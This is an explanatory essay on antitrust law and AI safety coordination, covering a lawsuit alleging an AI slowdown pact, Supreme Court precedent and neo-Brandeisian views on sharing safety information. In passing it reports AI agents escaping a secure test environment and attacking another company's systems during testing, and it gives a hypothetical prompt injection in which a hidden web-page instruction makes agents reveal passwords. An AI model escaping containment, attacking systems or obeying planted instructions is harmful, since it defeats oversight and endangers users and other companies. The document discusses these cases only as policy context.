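On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors, to slow the four companies' product improvements. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

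The four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they hope to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. Buying directly from the developers helps their case because federal antitrust law generally does not let indirect buyers recover damages.

The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and cite no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They describe Amodei's essay as the offer. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably on the same day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.

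The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They have little reason to, because the Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers* that even a real danger does not excuse an agreement to restrain competition. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also say they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

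### Whether the companies agreed to anything

A court can dismiss a lawsuit before anyone hands over documents if the complaint does not contain enough facts. The leading case is *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone and internet customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, but each might have decided on its own that expansion would be unprofitable. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior plus a bare claim of conspiracy was not enough.

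The customers in that case also quoted a chief executive who had told a newspaper that competing in a neighbor's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court read the remark in the context of the whole article and still found no plausible agreement.

Unlike the phone customers, who could point to years of matching behavior but very little communication, the AI subscribers in *Buist* can point to plenty of communication but sued so quickly that the companies had hardly had time to slow down.

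Press reports from September cover only the complaint, and the companies did not immediately comment on it. Their most obvious defense is that nobody promised to slow down. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quotes Musk's entire response, which was the three words of that title and expressed agreement without committing him to act. Altman did commit to something when he wrote "we will do the same", but he was referring to outside evaluators. Amodei had also written that some coordination on pace would need government support, so his essay is hard to read as an offer that a rival could accept by posting on social media.

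The plaintiffs can reply that an antitrust agreement need not be a formal promise. In *Container*, the box makers had only an understanding that each would answer the others' questions about prices. The plaintiffs could also quote Amodei's statement that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone loses that advantage, so if all four companies later delayed their models by similar amounts, they would find it harder to argue that each had decided independently.

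But the box makers had exchanged prices, and the Court could examine what followed. Without evidence of a delay or a specific commitment on pace, the claim of an agreement in *Buist* looks weak under *Twombly*. The claim is weakest against SpaceXAI, which Lehane did not name among the companies working together. A dismissal might not end the case, because courts often let plaintiffs amend their complaints.

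The companies can also argue that much of what they said was addressed to the government. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that competitors generally do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking for a law, even one that would restrain trade, so the plaintiffs' concession about lobbying is sensible. But this protection does not cover a private agreement that companies make while they wait for an answer, so the plaintiffs can cite Altman's remark about not waiting.

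The plaintiffs emphasize the order of events. Amodei said a waiver was necessary, no waiver existed, and OpenAI said it was going ahead. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite the question about legality as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed as proof of intent.

That inference holds only if Amodei wanted a waiver for the same conduct that OpenAI went ahead with. If he wanted one for limits on development speed and OpenAI went ahead with testing standards, nobody did the thing that required a waiver. The inference would also leave a company worse off for asking about the law.

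Lehane's disclosure that the talks had already lasted several weeks may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because it shows that three of the defendants had an opportunity to discuss pace privately. But the opportunity alone does not show that they agreed to anything. In *Twombly*, the Court did not think the phone companies' membership in some of the same trade associations suggested a conspiracy.

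### Slower progress as an injury

The plaintiffs' theory of harm is more convincing than their evidence of an agreement. They argue that subscribers lose value if rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". A product that improves more slowly at the same price is a worse bargain, as is one with a higher price.

Felstead cites a finding by the evaluator METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. Suppose competition would maintain that pace for another year, and an agreement stretches the doubling time to six months:

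- With competition, the models double three times and can complete tasks 8 times as long as before.
- Under the agreement, they double twice and can complete tasks 4 times as long.

Progress would still seem fast, as Amodei promised, but at the end of the year subscribers' models would be able to handle tasks only half as long as they could have without the slowdown.

Putting a price on the difference is much harder. If the slowdown made a subscription worth $5 a month less for six months, each subscriber would lose $30, or $90 once damages are tripled. For 10 million subscribers, the total would be $900 million. But an expert would have to estimate when the better models would otherwise have appeared, and even the developers cannot reliably predict their own research. The companies would answer that better safeguards make a model worth more, offsetting some of the loss.

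The timing also makes damages difficult to claim, because a subscriber who sued six days after the essay had probably lost very little by then. A threatened loss can justify an injunction, but a plaintiff cannot recover damages for a loss that has not happened.

### The argument over an agreed pause

Felstead explained the underlying legal problem more than two months before Amodei's essay. A pause by one company would do little good because, as Anthropic said, it would change only who was in the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause certain training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because the companies were not confident that the others would follow. Amanda Askell and colleagues had earlier described this situation as a collective action problem.

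A pause has to be joint to work. Anthropic wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts and ends the pause, and who decides. A company that accepted these terms would have a detailed agreement with its competitors about when not to improve or sell its products.

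Courts have reason to suspect such an agreement. Suppose two AI developers each earn 10 a month if both slow down, but one that secretly keeps racing earns 16. Like the two sellers in the earlier price example, each is tempted to cheat and needs a way to detect cheating by the other. The same kind of agreement can end a race to build unsafe AI or a price war, so a court cannot tell a safety pact from a cartel by its members' incentives.

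A cartel only takes money from buyers, while a pause might prevent a catastrophe. But judges may refuse to weigh that kind of benefit, for the reasons given in *Professional Engineers*.

Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting, but an agreement to pace still raises an antitrust problem. Competitors who agree to make 10% less of a product have restricted output even though their factories are still running. The distinction affects the size of the harm more than whether the agreement is illegal per se.

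Amodei called his outside evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, but they could be lawful or legally risky depending on their purpose. An evaluator who publishes whether Anthropic follows its own safety rules is simply an auditor, while one who assures Anthropic that OpenAI has kept to an agreed limit on pace is helping to enforce that limit. Agri Stats' audits had a similar effect among meat processors.

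Felstead favors a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, over a general exemption for AI developers. The Schiff–Banks bill, which would exempt some agreed delays, is one attempt at this. He also suggests that new agency guidelines could describe when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. He considers a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

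In November, Amodei moved closer to that solution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In September he had written that companies would coordinate on limits. He now described the second step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic would meanwhile take first steps on its own. This version has a much smaller antitrust problem than the original because it relies on a statute and on one company's own steps.

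### How officials responded

On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

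The two requests may be compatible. Regulation would bind companies that refused to cooperate, and an exemption would let the others start before Congress acted. But Ferguson had reason to be wary, because companies that could lawfully set their own limits might lose interest in stricter government limits. He was objecting to agreements on development, and the FTC might treat an exchange of jailbreaks differently.

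Two days later, a senior US official was more cautious, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Law360 also reported that Europe's top antitrust enforcer said competition between AI companies reduces risk. This conflicts with the case for a slowdown, which rests on the belief that competition makes developers careless.

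Amodei accepts part of the European view. He wrote in November that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. If so, rivals compete on safety, and a common standard could weaken that competition if companies did only what it required. He also thinks commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom. Both effects are plausible, and neither he nor the European official offered a measure of which is larger.

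While in Ireland, President Donald Trump had rejected pacing because he thought it would give China an advantage, an objection that had little to do with antitrust law. On September 14 he called fears about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". His administration later described the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position against competitors. According to Law360, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay had called for a narrow waiver.

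The assumptions behind the China argument and the moat argument could both be true. A slowdown might hurt the leading American developers by letting Chinese rivals gain on them, while an exemption might help them by protecting them from American startups.

Some Republican senators were more willing to legislate than Trump was. Jim Banks had cosponsored the exemption bill. John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a proposal about catastrophic risks, and OpenAI said it was open to that proposal. Support for either measure did not imply support for Amodei's plan.

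On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord does not slow anyone down, so it does not raise the issue in *Buist*.

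If the companies had agreed in front of the president to limit how fast they developed AI, his approval would not have protected them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their program of buying up surplus gasoline, but the Supreme Court held that officials could not give them immunity without authority from Congress.

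### What the suit means for ordinary safety exchanges

The safe harbors never bound private plaintiffs, so the *Buist* subscribers could have filed the same complaint even if the agencies had kept their guidance. New guidelines would not stop such a suit either.

The plaintiffs object to an agreement on pace and do not challenge warnings about jailbreaks. But if the court lets the case continue, it will reach discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The plaintiffs could then ask for emails, meeting notes and messages between the companies' safety teams, including those about the planned standards body. Discovery in antitrust cases can cost so much that defendants settle weak claims to avoid it, which is one reason the Supreme Court gave in *Twombly* for requiring a plausible complaint.

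The wording of those records could matter a great deal. If an engineer at one developer writes to a counterpart at another, "This prompt gets past our filter, and here is the fix," a plaintiff could do little with the message. But if the engineer adds, "We won't release the new model until you've fixed yours too," the message comes close to a promise about output. The engineer may only have meant to keep criminals from using the flaw, but a defense lawyer would have to explain that to a jury.

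In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI does not need anyone's permission to pause. But if its engineers had discussed the escape with Anthropic's that week, and Anthropic had then paused its own training, a plaintiff would want to know what the engineers had said to each other, even if each company had made its decision alone.

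The companies' best evidence would be notes showing that the engineers discussed only the technical failure and that each company decided separately what to do about it. Without notes, they would have to rely on witnesses' memories, possibly years later. Because they are being sued, the four defendants in *Buist* also have a legal duty to preserve relevant records, including old messages.

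## Brandeis's reasoning and neo-Brandeisian reasoning applied to AI developers

When the agencies withdrew their health care guidance in 2023, Lina Khan chaired the FTC and Jonathan Kanter headed the Antitrust Division. Both belonged to the neo-Brandeisian movement, whose members want antitrust law to limit concentrated private power, not only high prices. The movement is named after Louis Brandeis, who in 1921 defended lumber companies that shared far more information with one another than the withdrawn safety zone allowed. Members of the movement have since opposed an antitrust exemption for AI developers, so it matters whether Brandeis's reasoning supports their position.

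### What the movement takes from Brandeis

Khan set out the movement's principles five years before the withdrawals, when she was director of legal policy at the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly. The movement had broken with the Chicago School, whose ideas changed US antitrust law from the 1970s on. Chicago School thinkers wanted the law to promote efficiency, which they expected to lower prices for consumers. In her editorial *The New Brandeis Movement*, Khan (2018) objected that this approach had kept enforcers from seeing the harm that powerful companies do to workers, suppliers, innovators and independent entrepreneurs.

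She mainly took a political idea from Brandeis, who argued in 1912 that democracy requires "industrial liberty" as well as political and religious liberty. He feared that people with great economic power would also gain political power, and that others would have little freedom in their daily lives if one or two corporations could dictate terms to them.

Khan also rejected two common descriptions of the movement. She said it did not hold that "big is bad", since some industries, especially networks, tend naturally toward monopoly, and the government should regulate those instead of breaking them up. Nor did it want to use antitrust law to create jobs or reduce inequality. In her view, enforcers should look at a market's structure and whether competition works, not at any one outcome. She admired Brandeis as an opponent of concentrated power but did not mention trade associations, the lumber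 case, or his belief that rivals should know one another's prices.

Kanter, whom the Federalist Society calls a leading advocate of the neo-Brandeisian school, made similar arguments in office. Kanter (2022) said at Georgetown University that enforcement "supports economic liberty and protects our democracy" (*Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Keynote Speech*). In his first major speech, he had presented protecting "political and economic democracy" as the law's core purpose, according to the Open Markets Institute's *AAG Kanter Makes Clear That Antitrust Law Is the People’s Law*. In his farewell speech in December 2024, reported by Common Dreams, he complained of huge companies' "coercive private taxation and regulation". Brandeis's dissent similarly treated coercion as the wrong, although he was defending 365 lumber firms and Kanter was talking about companies richer than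 most governments.

### Philosophy or data analysis

Doha Mekki, Kanter's deputy, gave mostly technical reasons for withdrawing the guidance. She argued that software could now extract useful information about competitors from old or averaged data. A Chicago School economist could accept that argument without sharing any of Khan's views about democracy.

Enforcers outside the movement have shared this concern. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, by then the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he added that his team talked about this every day.

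But better data analysis does not explain why the agencies withdrew their safety zones for hospital mergers and joint purchasing along with the survey conditions. A general distrust of lenient guidance is a more likely explanation. The FTC's complaint about wage surveys also fits Khan's view that enforcers had neglected workers.

The withdrawals fit the movement badly in one respect, because antimonopoly writers often prefer rules made in advance, as Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) do for AI. The safety zone was such a rule, and the agencies replaced it with case-by-case judgment instead of a stricter rule. Changes in data analysis probably made the old conditions hard to defend, while the enforcers' philosophy made them more comfortable with having no safe harbor.

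### Whether the withdrawals contradict Brandeis

Brandeis thought rivals should not have to compete blindly. The lumber association's weekly sales lists would have failed the safety zone's conditions on age and identification. If he could accept those lists, he would hardly have objected to a four-month-old average of nurses' wages. On this reading, the enforcers who invoked his name rejected one of his best-known opinions.

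The criticism is fair about their attitude but overstates the legal point. Brandeis was deciding what the Sherman Act prohibits, whereas the agencies only stopped promising not to challenge certain surveys. An official can believe that most surveys are lawful and still be unwilling to make that promise about all of them.

Brandeis also favored the case-by-case method that the FTC said it would use instead of the safe harbors. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. United States* (1918), he told judges to consider the facts peculiar to a business, its condition before and after the restraint, and the restraint's purpose and effect. The number of contributors to a survey reveals very little about these factors.

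Brandeis might have worried more about the cost of studying each business in detail. A large hospital chain can pay a lawyer to review a wage survey, but a rural clinic may stop taking part.

### Small firms and open reports

A defender of the enforcers could answer that Brandeis tolerated only some exchanges. The lumber companies were numerous, and he believed their reports were open to everybody. Agri Stats served a far more concentrated industry and kept its reports from buyers and workers. Brandeis joined the Court in condemning the linseed oil firms' secretive exchange, so he would probably have condemned the Agri Stats exchange too.

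That is a good defense of the lawsuit, but Agri Stats was already outside the safety zone. To see what the withdrawals did, suppose that forty rural clinics employ 10% of a region's nurses. They publish the average wage they paid nurses four months earlier and send it to every nurse. In a nearby city, five hospitals of similar size employ almost all the nurses and share the same kind of average only with one another. Both surveys could have qualified for the 1996 safety zone, but Brandeis's reasoning supports the clinics' survey and counts heavily against the hospitals'.

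Enforcers who followed Brandeis closely would have kept the protection for the clinics and ended it for the hospitals, by limiting the participants' combined market share and requiring openness. Khan and Kanter instead ended it for both. The DOJ later insisted on wider access to data in its proposed settlement with Agri Stats, but by then they had been out of office for more than a year.

### Economics and computing since 1921

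One can also argue that the two should not be compared at all. Brandeis wrote before economists had analyzed in detail how the rapid detection of price cuts can keep prices high. George Stigler, a leading member of the Chicago School, published the best-known early account in 1964. Brandeis also imagined a mill owner who read a report and then decided what to charge. A landlord using software such as RealPage's may leave most of that decision to the program. Brandeis's dissent is hard to apply to that arrangement because he relied so much on each producer's own judgment.

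The point about economics is weaker than the one about computing. The government's lawyers had made much the same economic argument in the lumber case, so Brandeis knew the central idea, though not the mathematics. He thought the reports were lawful even if they had raised prices. His disagreement with modern courts is more about what antitrust law should protect than about how markets work.

The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, a prominent critic of the neo-Brandeisians, disagrees with them on the same point. His *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement?* considers how far they restate the ideas of earlier movements. He defends the consumer welfare standard, under which the law should aim for high output, low prices and good quality, and argues that protecting small businesses often conflicts with those aims. In the lumber case, for example, a small mill owner learned what others charged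 and raised his oak price by $6, which benefited him but made his customers pay more.

Khan answered in 2018 that the consumer welfare standard had failed even on its own terms, because studies had found higher prices and markups under it. That is a reason to enforce the law more strictly, but it does not settle who should have had the mill owner's $6. Her emphasis on the competitive process does not settle it either, because the mill owner set his own price but had his competitors' help in doing so.

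Hovenkamp's standard and Khan's principles conflict less over AI safety. If two developers share a jailbreak and both repair their models, customers get a better product and nobody has a reason to raise prices, so both approaches could allow the exchange. They are more likely to conflict when the developers are very large, because a neo-Brandeisian would also ask what power the exchange gives them. Brandeis's dissent never became law and has no legal authority on such questions, but it is still sensible to ask who takes part and who else can see the information.

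### Who may coordinate

In *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (2020), the law professor Sanjukta Paul argues that antitrust law decides where businesses must compete and where they may coordinate, and that it allows the most coordination within a single firm. A company that owns fifty mills can set one price for all of them, but fifty separate mill owners may not agree on a price. Brandeis noticed the same imbalance when he warned that the lumber companies might merge if they could not share statistics.

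Some critics think it inconsistent to want tougher enforcement against large companies and more freedom for small ones to cooperate. Paul replies that it is inconsistent only if the law's sole purpose is to promote competition. Paul argues that the law already gives coordination rights to some and denies them to others, so giving more to small businesses and workers would be a different allocation, which would need as much justification as the present one. Paul goes further than Khan, who still described the law's aim as protecting competition.

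Paul's argument applies easily to AI startups. If two of them exchange test results on unreleased models, a plaintiff can challenge the exchange as an agreement under Section 1. If a large developer buys both, their engineers can share every result, because the Supreme Court decided in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire. The government might challenge the purchase as an illegal merger, but Section 1 would not cover the engineers' conversations afterward. Small companies therefore face more legal risk than a large one for the same safety work.

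The argument does not settle whether the largest developers should be exempt. They already have extensive rights to coordinate inside their own companies, which is a reason not to give them more. But Paul also wants lawmakers to treat coordination rights as a public resource and explain openly why they grant them. Preventing a catastrophe could be sufficient reason, especially if the companies had to give the public something in return, such as access to their findings.

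### The forum and an open incident database

Brandeis's defense of the lumber companies relied on six features of their exchange. The table applies them to two ways of sharing information about AI safety. One is the confidential agreement between the Frontier Model Forum's members. The other is a hypothetical database that anyone could read and any developer could send incident reports to. It would resemble METR's public list of incidents, except that developers would report to it directly.

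| Brandeis's feature | Forum's exchange | Open incident database |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm sets its own prices and output | Yes, as far as outsiders know | Yes |
| Nobody can make participants follow advice | Probably; the agreement is voluntary | Yes |
| Buyers, the public and the government see the information | No | Yes, except for details too dangerous to publish |
| Participants are many, independent and not dominant | No; six companies, including several of the largest developers | Possibly many, but the largest would supply much of the information |
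| Smaller firms learn what larger rivals already know | Not if they are outside the forum | Yes |
| A ban would encourage mergers | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The forum does best on the first feature, because its agreement does not cover prices. A developer cannot learn from a jailbreak that a competitor has offered a customer a discount, so sharing jailbreaks cannot help it punish price cuts. Clarke, who wrote the majority opinion against the lumber companies, would have had much less to object to, except perhaps reports on unreleased models.

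Size counts against the forum, but people disagree about how concentrated the industry is. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He pointed to at least five frontier developers that kept overtaking one another. Barnett (2026), who criticizes what he calls "anti-monopoly groupthink", uses the term "precrime antitrust" when discussing generative AI. The Open Markets Institute, however, wrote in September of "today's monopolies in cloud and AI technologies".

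Baasch had good evidence that the developers were competing, but Brandeis was concerned with the combined power of an exchange's members. An agreement among five companies that compete hard can eliminate more competition than one among five that stopped competing long ago.

Secrecy also counts against the forum, but for a different reason than it would in the lumber industry, where sellers with private information could have bargained for a higher price. The text of a jailbreak gives a developer little advantage over a bank that buys its model. The bank would benefit more from knowing how many serious weaknesses the developer had found and how quickly it had repaired them. The forum could publish such totals after the repairs and give full reports only to the government.

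An open database is closer to Brandeis's idea of helping small firms catch up. According to a U.S. Department of Justice summary of a talk by the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, AI researchers in the 2010s tended to publish their data, code and performance results, which let startups build on their work. A public incident report could help startups in a similar way, but it would not give them the computing power or engineers to test for the same fault in their own models. Narechania and Sitaraman warn of a "false promise" in relying on open-source AI for competition, and a database would have some of the same limits.

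### The objection to an exemption

Arnav Rao leads AI policy at the Open Markets Institute, where Khan once worked. In October 2026, Hanley and Rao dismissed the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse, but they did not reject safety talks. According to the summary on Washington Monthly's *Arnav Rao* page, there is a way to structure such talks "until we have real leadership in Congress and the White House". Private talks would therefore be temporary, and elected officials would eventually take charge.

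This fits Khan's principles, since she wanted public regulation in industries that tend toward monopoly. An exemption for an agreed slowdown would instead let the developers set their own limits. Safety talks would also fit her principles better if government officials attended, smaller developers could join, and the results were made public when safe.

Opposition to an exemption extends beyond the neo-Brandeisian movement. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the agency's Republican chairman, was also suspicious of the idea in September, though he was giving his personal opinion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes its panel, most of whose members opposed an exemption, as coming from across a wide political spectrum.

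Showing that the request is a ruse is harder, because that is a claim about motives. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the regulations it supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. That is some evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants regulation to keep out competitors. But it has little bearing on the requested antitrust exemption, which would protect Anthropic from lawsuits rather than burden it as rules for large developers do.

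Hanley and Rao's conclusion does not depend on bad motives, though. Sincere engineers may write a safety standard around the methods their own company uses because they know those methods best. A startup with a cheaper method could then lose customers, and an exemption might make it harder for the startup to sue.

### Why large developers are hard to leave out

If large developers could not take part in safety exchanges, most of the important information would be missing. In the lumber industry, every mill knew its own sales, so even the smallest had something to contribute, but information about the most capable AI models is concentrated in a few companies. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the cyberattacks of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, with models that the public could not use. Hugging Face could see what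 OpenAI's agents did to its systems, but OpenAI had the records of how it had trained and instructed them. Startups could not have found out why the agents attacked by sharing what they knew with each other.

Brandeis's preference for small participants is hard to apply to AI. He defended the lumber exchange partly because it gave small mills knowledge that the largest producers could buy. A small AI developer can get comparable knowledge only if a large one discloses it. By his reasoning, it makes more sense to limit what large developers can do with an exchange than to exclude them.

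Still, needing large developers' information does not justify letting them share it only with one another or exempting them from antitrust law. MacCarthy and Beier want legal safeguards for the development process itself. Congress could require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, which could then warn companies of every size. This would not require an agreement among the developers.

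Private contact is hardest to replace in an emergency. Suppose a large developer discovers on a Friday evening that a hidden instruction on a web page makes its agents reveal passwords. The same trick works on models from two large rivals and a startup. Publishing it would help attackers, and a regulator might not pass on a warning until Monday. If the developer used only a private group that included the two rivals, the startup would remain vulnerable over the weekend. The companies could discuss the flaw without mentioning prices or release dates. A rule closer to Brandeis's reasoning would let the developer call all three immediately, but require it to send the government a copy of the warning and publish the flaw once everyone had repaired it.
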